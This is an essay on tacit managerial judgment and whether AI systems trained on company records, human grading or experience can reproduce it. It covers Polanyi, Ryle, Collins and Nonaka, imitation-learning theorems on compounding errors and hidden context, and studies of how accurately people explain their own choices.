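# Tacit managerial judgment, training data and AI executives

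## What tacit managerial judgment is, and how AI systems are trained

Tacit managerial judgment is the part of a manager's skill at making good decisions that the manager cannot fully explain. *Managerial judgment* means choosing well for an organization when goals conflict, information is partial and no rule settles the matter. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Philosophers and sociologists have argued about tacit knowledge since the middle of the twentieth century, and management scholars widely adopted the term in the 1990s. Tacit knowledge now matters to AI developers, who build their systems largely from records of what people wrote and did.

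Take an ordinary decision. A company is replacing its billing software. The project is four months late and has used three quarters of its budget, and the head of operations must decide this week whether to cancel it. She draws on roughly the following:

| What she uses | Written trace |
|---|---|
| Spending to date and missed milestones | Yes, in the accounts and the project plan |
| The project lead's estimate of ten more weeks | Yes, in Monday's status report |
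| Her knowledge that this lead always promises too early | Partial: old reports hold his estimates and the real dates, but nobody has set them side by side |
| A talk in the parking lot, where the best engineer told her he is leaving | None |
| Her sense that cancelling now, a month before the largest customer renews, would do more harm than cancelling in spring | Only the renewal date |

Suppose she lets the project run until spring. The minutes will probably give the ten-week estimate as the reason, though it is the one item on the list she did not believe. Anyone who studies the file later will find her decision with a misleading explanation. *Hidden context* is information that the expert used but the record lacks, and it becomes a formal problem for any system that learns by copying.

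### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell." The organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas (2002) explains what he meant in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* Polanyi's best-known example is the cyclist, who stays up by steering through a series of curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a quarter of the curvature. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner. A rule guides action only once a person has absorbed it so thoroughly that they no longer attend to it. This rule also leaves out many other things that cyclists handle without knowing what they are.

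Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone driving a nail has focal awareness of the nail while relying on a subsidiary awareness of how the hammer feels in the palm. Nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once, which is why a pianist who starts to watch her own fingers stumbles.

His medical example is closer to management. A student in a course on chest X-rays sees the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects the experts of inventing the rest. If he persists, he stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, and eventually scars and signs of disease. A manager who has sat through two hundred status meetings may similarly hear trouble in a project lead's report and struggle to explain how.

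Polanyi also held that an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up rules of the craft that the master himself could not state. A machine trained on examples may likewise be able to learn a skill that nobody can describe. But the apprentice sees what the master sees, while a system trained on company files has only the files. Knowledge can be missing from those files even when it is easy to put into words, as with the parking-lot talk, which would fit in one sentence. The files can also hold evidence of knowledge that can't be put into words. They contain every date on which this manager has cancelled a project, though nobody could state the sense of timing behind those decisions.

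The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowledge of facts, such as knowing *that* the contract renews in May, from ability, such as knowing *how* to tell a customer bad news. He argued that intelligent action does not always consist in consulting a proposition and then applying it, because a person can apply a proposition well or badly. If applying it well meant consulting a second proposition, the second would need applying too, and the series would never end. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of an instruction manual. To follow it, one must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one, and if that skill also consisted of following instructions, it would require higher-order instructions. Some skills must therefore work without instructions. "Cancel a project when finishing it costs more than it is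 worth" is a sound rule, but a manager still has to estimate the project's cost and worth and notice when the rule does not fit.

Most academic philosophers have sided with Ryle in treating knowing how and knowing that as distinct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. The opposing view, intellectualism, holds that knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) traces the current debate to the intellectualist account that Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson published in 2001. The outcome matters less for AI than one might expect, because Ryle's regress shows that instructions cannot cover everything but leaves open how much can be learned from examples.

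### What nobody has said and what nobody can say

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks the single term "tacit knowledge" has hidden the differences between three things. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unspoken simply because someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* describes it as what people could put into words if someone made the effort. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person gets it by living in the group. Collins gives the example of a martial artist who could win by hitting his opponent on the head with a baseball bat, but this would not be a right move, because the group decides which moves are right.

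Collins holds that the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that the collective kind cannot, as far as anyone can now foresee. He adds that the three usually occur together and feel alike to a person who lacks them, because the way to acquire each is to spend time with someone who has it.

The billing project involves mainly relational and collective tacit knowledge. The relational part includes the engineer's secret plan to leave and the lead's habit of promising early, which the manager could explain to a successor in a minute but would hardly write in a report. Her sense of timing is largely collective, because it depends on how much lateness this company tolerates and how its staff and customers would interpret a cancellation. The body plays a smaller part, perhaps in hearing strain in a voice. If this sorting is right, a good deal of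 managerial judgment is unspoken only because nobody asked about it or dared to say it, and better records could capture it. Collective knowledge is harder to capture. Collins argues that machines have no knowledge at all, since they do not share human social life. He wrote that before developers had trained systems on the written output of whole societies, and how much collective knowledge such text carries is now an empirical question.

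AI researchers often use "tacit knowledge" to mean only the relational kind. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built a software agent that questions simulated employees until it can describe what each column in a company data table means and which variables are useful. An employee could type out all of this on request. An agent that collects it well solves a real problem for companies, but Polanyi was concerned with knowledge that people can't fully put into words.

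The best-known theory of tacit knowledge in management studies is Ikujiro Nonaka's. He held that organizations create new knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms in four ways. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together (socialization), put it into words or models (externalization), merge explicit pieces (combination), and absorb explicit knowledge through practice until it is tacit (internalization). His usual example is a bread-making machine that the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita launched in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She described his kneading as a "twisting stretch", and after a year of trial and error the engineers reproduced the movement with ribs inside the dough case.

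Tsoukas objects that Nonaka misreads Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as a set of rules that nobody has yet written down. For Polanyi, a tacit skill exists only in use, and a person who turns their attention to its parts loses it. Tanaka learned more from the baker than her phrase conveyed. *Tacit Knowledge Revisited*, a review of some 60 papers in three knowledge-management journals, found that authors frequently misinterpreted Polanyi and in some cases may not have read him.

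In their reply, *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) concede that, at one extreme, tacit knowledge is part of the body's functioning and cannot be represented in language, drawings or manuals. But they maintain that knowledge lies along a continuum, and that some tacit knowledge can become more explicit, changing in the process. One of their examples is a diesel engine maker whose senior designers had an overview in their heads of how the parts of a design, and the people working on them, fitted together. When those designers moved on, costly oversights became more frequent. Researchers then proposed a simple explicit measure, a designer's confidence that a given parameter had settled, which gave the others some of that overview.

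Tsoukas makes the better case about how to read Polanyi. The two sides are closer on what can be done in practice than their tone suggests, because both accept that the machine made good bread but did not capture all of the baker's skill. Collins thinks a machine can take over much of what a master baker does, but not the judgment of whether the loaf is good enough. The corresponding judgment for a manager is whether a late project is still acceptable.

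### A job done mostly by talking

Even knowledge that managers do put into words may leave no record, because they mostly say it aloud. In the 1960s Henry Mintzberg, then a doctoral student at MIT, sat with five American chief executives for a week each and logged every contact and piece of mail. They ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a technology company and a maker of consumer goods. Mintzberg (1970), in *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work*, accounts for 202 hours of work:

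| Activity | Share of time | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings | 59% | 68 minutes |
| Desk work | 22% | about 15 minutes |
| Unscheduled meetings | 10% | 12 minutes |
| Telephone calls | 6% | 6 minutes |
| Tours of the premises | 3% | about 11 minutes |

The managers therefore spent nearly four fifths of their time talking or walking about. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. One two-person meeting covered fifteen topics in eighteen minutes.

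A recording of all this talk would still have been hard to interpret. Mintzberg lists examples of what he calls double-talk. A manager who asks a colleague's opinion of Martin for a job may only want Martin to hear that he is in the running. A subordinate who shows the boss a floor plan may be protecting himself in case the plan goes wrong. Mintzberg classified contacts by their ostensible purpose unless the real one was obvious. Although he was in the room for most of them, he still had to ask the executive when he was in serious doubt.

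Mintzberg studied only five executives in one decade. Lance Kurke and Howard Aldrich repeated his study with four top managers, and *Mintzberg was Right!* (1983) reports agreement on every important point. According to OpenStax's *What do managers do to help organizations achieve top performance?*, the management scholar John Kotter found that general managers spent only a quarter of their time alone. Email, chat and automatic transcripts of video calls have since put more of managers' conversations in writing, which helps explain why AI developers now pay for workplace records. In *The Manager's Job*, his 1975 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Mintzberg concluded more broadly that the procedures managers use to schedule, weigh information and decide remain "locked deep inside their brains".

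### Three sources of training

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots and software agents, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to improve the output by some measure. Developers take that measure from three main sources, and most current systems use all three.

The first is text and records. The model reads a passage and predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual word more probable. Repeated over trillions of words, this yields a system that can continue almost any kind of document. *Imitation learning* applies the same idea to actions. It uses *demonstration data*, records of what skilled people did in given situations, to train a system to act as they did. In the simplest version, *behavior cloning*, the system takes a recorded situation and predicts the expert's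 action. For late projects, the situation would be the project file and the action would be "cancel" or "continue." Nobody has to state a reason, so the method can in principle pick up habits that the manager could never describe, but it will also copy her mistakes. Developers can try to filter out those mistakes with an *outcome label*, a later result such as profit that marks an earlier decision as good or bad, although a bad decision sometimes turns out well.

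Human grading is the second source. People pick the better of two answers from the system. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model toward answers that the second one scores highly. Some tacit knowledge can reach the system this way too, since an experienced manager may see at once which of two memos is sound without being able to say why. Developers often give graders a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, to make them more consistent, and the grades then depend more on what the rubric's writer could put into words. With or without a rubric, graders usually never learn what would have happened if a company had followed the memo.

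The third source is the results of the system's own actions. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, something measures the result, and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. This works best where results are quick and easy to check, as when a computer runs a program's tests or verifies a proof. The results of managers' decisions come slowly and have many causes, and a company that cancels a project never finds out whether it would have succeeded. A *simulated company*, a computer model of a business in which the system makes the decisions, gives results within minutes, but they are only as realistic as the model.

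Results are one kind of *interactive feedback*, which is whatever a learner finds out by acting itself, including an expert's corrections. The head of operations probably learned about the lead's optimism by believing him once and suffering the consequences. A system that acts and sees what follows could learn the same thing, even if no record mentioned it.

### Advising and deciding

An *AI executive* is an AI system with standing authority to make an organization's decisions, such as those on prices, spending or hiring, and not only to advise. A practical test for distinguishing it from an adviser is whether its choices take effect if no person acts. Much writing on AI for managers is about advisers. *What Every CEO Should Know About AI* (Dörfler, 2022), for example, discusses how chief executives should divide tasks between human experts and AI, with the chief executive remaining in charge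 of the division. The distinction can blur in practice, since a manager who approves every recommendation unread has effectively handed over the decision.

The difference between advising and deciding matters most for knowledge that was never written down. If an AI adviser reads the accounts and the status report and recommends keeping the billing project, the head of operations can weigh that against what the engineer told her in the parking lot about leaving. If the same system has the authority to decide, the engineer's departure counts only if someone tells the system about it or the system prompts someone for it.

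## When recorded decisions are enough to copy an expert: formal results

A company that wanted an AI system to handle late projects the way its head of operations does could start from records of the projects she has already run. Whether those records are enough is partly a mathematical question, and machine-learning researchers have proved a good deal about it. Their theorems apply to any expert who makes a series of decisions, such as a driver, a pilot or a manager. How useful each theorem is for management depends on whether managers' work satisfies its assumptions.

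A system that learns from an expert's recorded decisions can fail in two ways. It may make small mistakes that lead it into situations the expert never faced, where it has nothing to copy. Or the expert may have based decisions on context that is missing from the records. More records can fix the first problem under certain conditions, but they often don't help with the second.

### What behavior cloning computes

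Suppose the company has records of n projects, each with H decisions. For every decision, the record holds the situation x (the project file as it stood that week) and the action a that the manager took. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, or a probability to each possible action. The developer fixes a set of candidate policies, in practice all the possible settings of a neural network. In its most basic form, behavior cloning picks the candidate that disagrees with the manager least often:

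minimize (1/nH) × (number of recorded decisions where π(x) ≠ a)

Most developers use a smoother version, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyze in detail:

minimize the sum, over all recorded decisions, of log(1/π(a | x))

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the manager took. The penalty is large when this probability is low. Language models learn to predict the next word using the same formula.

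Neither formula includes the decision's outcome. Training rewards a clone, meaning a system built this way, only for agreeing with the manager. The theorems concern how much worse its results will be than hers.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a clone picks the manager's action 99% of the time in situations drawn from her own projects, and it runs a project with 100 decisions, which is about two years of weekly decisions. If it can repair every mistake at the next decision, it gets one decision wrong on average (100 × 0.01 = 1).

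Now suppose it never recovers. Its first error leads to situations that appear nowhere in the records, and every later decision is wrong too. Write ε for the error rate. The chance that the first error comes at decision t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and that error costs H − t + 1 decisions. Adding up over all t gives about 37 lost decisions out of 100. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum to explain informally why errors compound. Other values show how strongly the length of the project matters:

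| Error rate | Decisions | Lost if the clone never recovers | Lost if it repairs every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the project's length nearly quadruples the loss when the clone can't recover, but only doubles it when the clone can.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives general bounds on how much worse a clone can do than the expert it copies. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Over H decisions, a clone with error rate ε in the expert's situations loses at most H²ε more than the expert, and for some problems the extra loss grows with the square of H. A better bound, uHε, holds if ε is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. Here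 u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterward. It is small if the expert could recover in a few steps, but it can be as large as H if one mistake spoils everything that follows, and the second bound is then also H²ε.

Some management decisions are easy to correct, and others are hard to reverse. A manager who orders too much stock in March can order less in April, but can't easily reassemble a team dispersed after a cancelled project or win back a customer who has left.

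### Corrections in the learner's own situations

The second bound requires a low error rate in situations that the learner's own behavior brings about, and the expert's records contain few of those. Ross and colleagues' method for collecting them is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert runs some projects, and the developer trains a clone on the records.
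2. The clone runs projects itself. For each situation it reaches, the expert states what she would have done there.
3. The developer adds these answers to the earlier records and trains a new clone on everything.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3, then keeps the version that tests best.

The training data comes to include the situations the clone gets itself into, each paired with what the expert would do there. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, with ample data in each, at least one version of the clone does worse than the expert by at most about uHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy over all the situations met in training. In their tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game, where a human supplied the steering, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the moves.

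A racing game can be restarted after a crash, but a company using DAgger would have to let the clone make real mistakes on real projects, round after round. At one decision a week, a single 100-decision project takes about two years. Having the clone only recommend, and logging every disagreement while the manager keeps deciding, may be safer, but her decisions would then determine which situations come up. The company would mostly get more of the records it already had, and few from the situations the clone's own decisions would lead to, which are the ones DAgger needs.

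The theorem also assumes an expert who can give the right action in any situation the learner reaches. Her knowledge can be tacit, because she only has to decide, not explain. But she would be judging from a file, without the parking-lot talk and the strain in someone's voice that she would have picked up if she had run the project herself.

### How many records are enough

These bounds take the error rate as given, but a company starts with a fixed number of records. Rajaraman and colleagues study how well any method can do with n recorded projects when there are S possible situations and each must be learned separately. They show that for every method there is some problem on which it falls short of the expert by an amount on the order of S × H²/n. This holds even if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and even if the learner can run n projects itself and query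 the expert throughout. Some situations will never come up in n projects, so the learner won't know what the expert would do in them or where each action leads.

Plain behavior cloning already achieves this rate, so access to the expert doesn't help in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which applies only when mistakes are easy to repair, because the worst case includes mistakes that are not. Knowing in advance where each action leads does help, since the shortfall then grows at most with H to the power 1.5 if the expert is consistent. Robot builders with a good simulator may know this, but a manager seldom knows so precisely how customers and staff will respond.

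Treating every situation separately is also pessimistic. A manager who has seen forty late software projects has learned something about the forty-first. Foster and colleagues allow for this by counting candidate policies instead of situations. If the expert is consistent and her policy is among M candidates, then with probability 1 − δ the clone's shortfall is at most

8R × log(2M/δ)/n

where R is the most that a whole project can be worth. The number of decisions, H, does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded projects and 95% confidence, the clone loses at most 14% of R, whether a project involves ten decisions or a thousand.

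This is consistent with the 37 lost decisions because that calculation held the error rate at 1% per decision however long the project lasted. Under the conditions that Foster and colleagues set, the error rate per decision falls as projects lengthen, because a longer project gives a wrong candidate more chances to disagree with the expert and be ruled out. Their proof compares whole projects. The clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same in her projects as in the clone's. If few of her projects contain any decision on which the clone would disagree with her, the same will be true of the projects it runs.

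The result requires a single policy that serves for the whole project. If each week needed a separately learned rule, the bound would again depend on the project's length. Management may partly meet this condition, since a manager's sense of lateness in month two probably overlaps a good deal with her sense of it in month twenty. The result also requires the total stakes to stay fixed as the number of decisions grows. That is reasonable for a project with a set budget, but not for an AI executive that runs a business indefinitely and puts something new at risk each week. In that case the upper bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to H, which is still much better than H².

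Foster and colleagues tested the theory on simulated tasks. Clones of a walking figure and of an Atari player did no worse as the task grew longer. Clones that had to close a string of open brackets in the right order got worse, because longer strings require a more complicated policy. Long projects may be more like the bracket task, since somebody has to remember and keep each promise made along the way.

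If an expert sometimes acts differently in identical situations, such as by approving a file on Monday that they would reject on Friday, halving the clone's shortfall can take four times as many records instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues prove that in general no learner can avoid this, even one that can query the expert.

They also construct problems where interaction helps a great deal for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the expert's opening move is hard to predict, but a wrong opening is easy to remedy. A clone needs very many records to learn the opening, while DAgger learns the remedy from a few episodes. In another, the learner benefits from being told how bad each action would be as well as which one the expert prefers, but only if it can ask about situations it has reached itself. They call these examples somewhat contrived, though a manager who answers "that would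 lose us the customer" is giving this kind of feedback about how bad an action would be.

These results assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates. If she acts on information that is not in the file, no policy based only on the file can be hers.

### When the reason is not in the record

Suppose a manager approves a project exactly when a private conversation with its sponsor went well, which happens half the time. The log holds only the proposal, which contains no information about how the conversation went.

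In this log, she approved half of the proposals of every kind. A clone trained on it agrees with her 50% of the time, whether it approves everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. Training on ten million records instead of ten thousand doesn't help, because every record lacks the same fact. A routine check could easily miss the failure, since a clone that tosses a coin matches her approval rate.

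If a learner may ask, before each decision, how the conversation went, it can be right every time. Corrections after the decision, as in DAgger, would leave it at 50%, because the expert's verdict on one project gives it no information about the next conversation. Seeing the results of its decisions wouldn't help either. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner with two options, where a hidden factor determines which one is rewarded and may change every round. Even if the learner sees the reward for every choice, it picks the worse option half the time, however long it plays.

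Hidden context harms imitation only in some cases, which Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) identify in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. In their example, a system learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. Human drivers respond to the tail light of the car ahead, which the footage doesn't show. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the human always earns a reward of 1, but a clone that accelerates as often as humans did in each visible situation earns 0.5 on average.

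Zhang and colleagues start from a causal diagram, a chart with an arrow for each influence of one thing on another. They call the expert's performance *imitable* if the records determine a policy that would produce the same results as the expert in every world that fits the diagram, even if nobody has measured those results. Behavior cloning produces such a policy when the learner sees everything that went into the expert's decision. More generally, the performance is imitable if and only if the learner can observe some set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the result other than the action's own effect. The learner then copies how often the expert took each action given those facts.

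Whether recorded decisions are enough in the private conversation example depends on what the two people talked about. If they discussed whether the sponsor's team can deliver, the conversation bears on both the approval and the project's success, and no policy based on the proposal alone is sure to match the manager's results. If they talked about golf and the manager left in a good mood, the conversation affects only the approval. A clone will still disagree with her on half the proposals, but its projects will do as well as hers on average.

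The theorem assumes the diagram is known, which is the assumption a company is least likely to meet. Someone would have to list everything that influences both the manager's decisions and their results, including things she can't put into words, and omitting a single arrow can make imitation look possible when it isn't. The criterion is also strict because it requires imitation to succeed in every world that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that the frequencies in the records sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone does not.

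A follow-up paper, *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), extends the criterion to series of decisions. In its example, a human driver reacts to car horns, which a learner with only cameras can't hear. If the cameras cover every car that might cause the honking, the learner can work out when a horn would sound and match the human. Without a side camera, its reward drops from 1 to 0.5. So hidden context does no harm if the records contain whatever produced it. The head of operations' distrust of her project lead may be like this, because his old estimates and the real delivery dates are on file.

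Later decisions can also cancel earlier errors. Suppose a manager sets a provisional budget after a private conversation, then replaces it with a final one based only on recorded results. A clone that gets the provisional budget wrong can still match her in the end, as long as that budget has no lasting effects.

### Old records and newly visible context

A company might respond by starting to record what its logs have lacked, for instance by transcribing conversations. The new system would have this context, but its old demonstration data would not include it. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this arrangement in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* and find a problem with it.

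Suppose the manager approved 80% of the old proposals. The log would be the same whether 80% of the conversations went well and she approved after the good ones, or only 20% went well and she approved after the bad ones. A system that learned the wrong rule would make the opposite decision from hers after every new conversation, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such pairs of stories exist when there are at least as many contexts as actions, the context has no effect on what happens next in the record, and nobody knows how common each context was in the old data. Two policies then fit the records equally well, though one may be the best possible and the other the worst. Common sense rules out the perverse story about conversations, but it helps less with a subtle signal, such as whether an engineer's silence in a meeting counted for or against a project.

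At the other extreme, imitation succeeds if context doesn't affect how good a result is and the logged data covers every context the system will meet. Any policy that reproduces the log's overall pattern of situations and actions is then optimal. Management rarely meets these conditions, because managers mostly care about context that affects a decision's value. Real companies tend to fall between the two extremes, since context often leaves traces later. For example, if a conversation revealed that an engineer was unhappy, his resignation may appear in the personnel files a month later.

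Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that the learner can safely use the old records again if it can observe rewards as it acts. Their method repeatedly reweights the records to fit the contexts the learner meets, and they prove that it converges to an optimal policy. The company then needs a reward that the learner can observe, in addition to the records.

### Context that leaves traces in the history

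Some context stays the same for months. If a project lead's estimates are too optimistic in January, they probably still are in March, and a system that tracked them could learn this. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show that a clone can fail to learn from such a history even when the history contains all the evidence.

In their simplest test, a learner chooses repeatedly among five options, and the same one is right every time. The expert knows which one it is, but the learner sees only feedback after each choice, and some of that feedback is false. Suppose the expert picks the right option 90% of the time and the feedback is false 20% of the time. The learner starts with a random pick, say option 3, and the feedback is negative. A learner that treats this pick as its own guess now gives option 3 a 6% chance of being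 right. A clone gives it a 69% chance, because it has trained only on histories in which an expert did the picking, and so it treats the pick as evidence that option 3 is right. If it picks option 3 a second time and the feedback is still negative, its confidence rises to 95%.

Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. With some settings, their clones kept repeating the first choice and were right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps. Learners that had trained by acting matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The pattern recurred with simulated running robots, whose target speed only the expert could see. A clone performed worse when given the last five steps of history, but the performance of a robot trained with DAgger did not drop sharply when it was given the same history.

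Swamy and colleagues' theorem applies when the context stays fixed and can eventually be inferred from the history, and when an expert could recover from the early mistakes. A learner trained by acting then matches the expert's average results in the long run. For clones, they prove only a weaker bound that adds up all the early errors, and they show that some problems reach this bound. A lead's optimism is stable enough for the theorem to cover, but the long run is harder to reach when a manager sees perhaps a dozen estimates from one person. The theorem does not cover the talk in the parking lot, because it happened once and left no trace until the engineer resigned.

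Real records usually also contain disturbances that even the expert didn't notice. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) handles both kinds of hidden factor together. In its airline pricing example, experts set profit margins taking into account seasons and events that the data omits. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin, also shift the actual prices. A clone trained on the recorded prices therefore reproduces the effect of costs as if it were part of the experts' policy.

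Their remedy uses older history as what economists call an instrument. If a cost disturbance dies out within k steps, the history up to k steps ago is unrelated to today's disturbance but still helps predict today's situation. The method first learns to predict the recent history from the older history. It then looks for a policy whose predicted prices are right on average given the older history alone, so that the disturbances cancel out. Shao and colleagues tested it in a toy pricing simulation with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert undisturbed by costs. Plain clones scored close to 0, even with access to the history. The new method came closest to the expert, but its advantage over a method that ignores the experts' private knowledge almost disappeared when disturbances lasted 20 steps.

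The result relies on demanding assumptions: disturbances must add to the action and fade within a known time, which Shao and colleagues concede cannot generally be verified from data. Decisions about prices and budgets might fit, but a decision to cancel a project does not, because it is not a number with noise added. Their bound on the shortfall also includes a term for whatever cannot be inferred from the history about the experts' private knowledge. Extra records do not shrink this term, which is as large as it can be in the case of the private conversation.

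### Learning from experience

If experts' records fall short in these ways, a system might do better to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue that AI in general should do this. They say that imitation can bring a system to human competence in many tasks but is unlikely to take it much further, and that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human grading is also limited, because a grader who judges a plan before it is tried can't reward a strategy whose merits they don't see. Silver and Sutton instead want rewards that come from the world, such as profit, sales, costs and productivity.

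Their main evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs. AlphaZero similarly discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

Learning this way would spare a company from searching its files for the manager's knowledge, but it requires a usable reward. Company results are slow and have many causes, so they are a worse reward than a proof checker's verdict. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved beyond simulators with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They suggest that the user state a goal and a learned function choose and combine the relevant measurements, with the user's reported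 satisfaction used to correct the function over time. This may well help, but it still relies on human judgment. Someone has to judge whether a good quarter was worth an angry customer, possibly before the customer has decided whether to leave.

Learning from experience also takes many trials. Balazadeh and colleagues note that reinforcement learning commonly needs millions of training steps. A company that made 1,000 project decisions a month would need more than 8,000 years to match AlphaProof's hundred million attempts. Kumor and colleagues add that learning from scratch by trial and error is often impractical where a mistake can be severe and irreversible. Simulated companies can supply trials cheaply if they are realistic enough.

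Expert records can reduce the number of trials a learner needs, even when they are too incomplete to imitate. Balazadeh and colleagues use them to estimate which hidden contexts are likely, then let the learner find out by trial which one it is in. Experts usually take only a small fraction of the possible actions, so the learner has fewer to try. In their simulations, this method did better than both cloning and trial and error alone. It works if the experts chose nearly optimally and the hidden context stays fixed while the learner experiments. For project leads, the system would learn from old files the few ways their estimates tend to go wrong, then need only a few months with a new lead to find out which applies to him.

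## What experts leave out when asked to explain their decisions

If the head of operations' files don't include her reasons, the company can ask her for them. *Elicitation* means getting experts to state what they know, by interview, questionnaire or thinking aloud. It could supply context that old records don't contain, however many the company has, if her answers are accurate and complete. Researchers have tested the accuracy and completeness of such answers, mostly with students and surgeons.

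### Confident reasons that were wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

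In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Learning "ocean" with "moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

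A third experiment suggests where such explanations come from. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, some of them in a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups probably drew on a shared idea of what ought to move a reader. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by a theory of what would plausibly cause them, and are right when the theory happens to fit. A manager asked in the summer why she let a late project run might sincerely cite the ten-week estimate, because estimates are the kind of thing managers act on.

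These experiments have limits, most of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. About half of the students who said "Tide" after learning the word pair would have said it anyway, so "my mother uses it" was probably true for some of them.

A larger recent test found people much better at explaining their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, which differed in nine features, and then report how much each feature had counted. The average correlations between these reports and the weights that best explained the participants' choices were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films (1 is perfect agreement).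 Observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated that person's weights less accurately, which suggests that participants were not simply inferring their reasons from their own behavior. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the rest were also accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the homes study, every feature was named on the screen, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think of a stocking's place on the table. A manager comparing three bids on price, quality and delivery date is in the same position as the participants in the homes study, but when she senses trouble in a status meeting, she is closer to the shoppers.

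### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of when people can report their thoughts. At any moment, a person attends to a small amount of information, held in short-term memory, and can put it into words. People who think aloud while working report this information while they are attending to it. If they explain afterwards instead, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and when that is difficult, they may make up a plausible answer without noticing.

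On this theory, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were bound to produce poor answers. Some researchers asked too late, and others asked questions that people could answer from general knowledge without consulting memory. Still others asked for something that had never been in the person's mind, such as how they would have reacted under different conditions. A manager asked whether she would have cancelled the project under another lead is also guessing.

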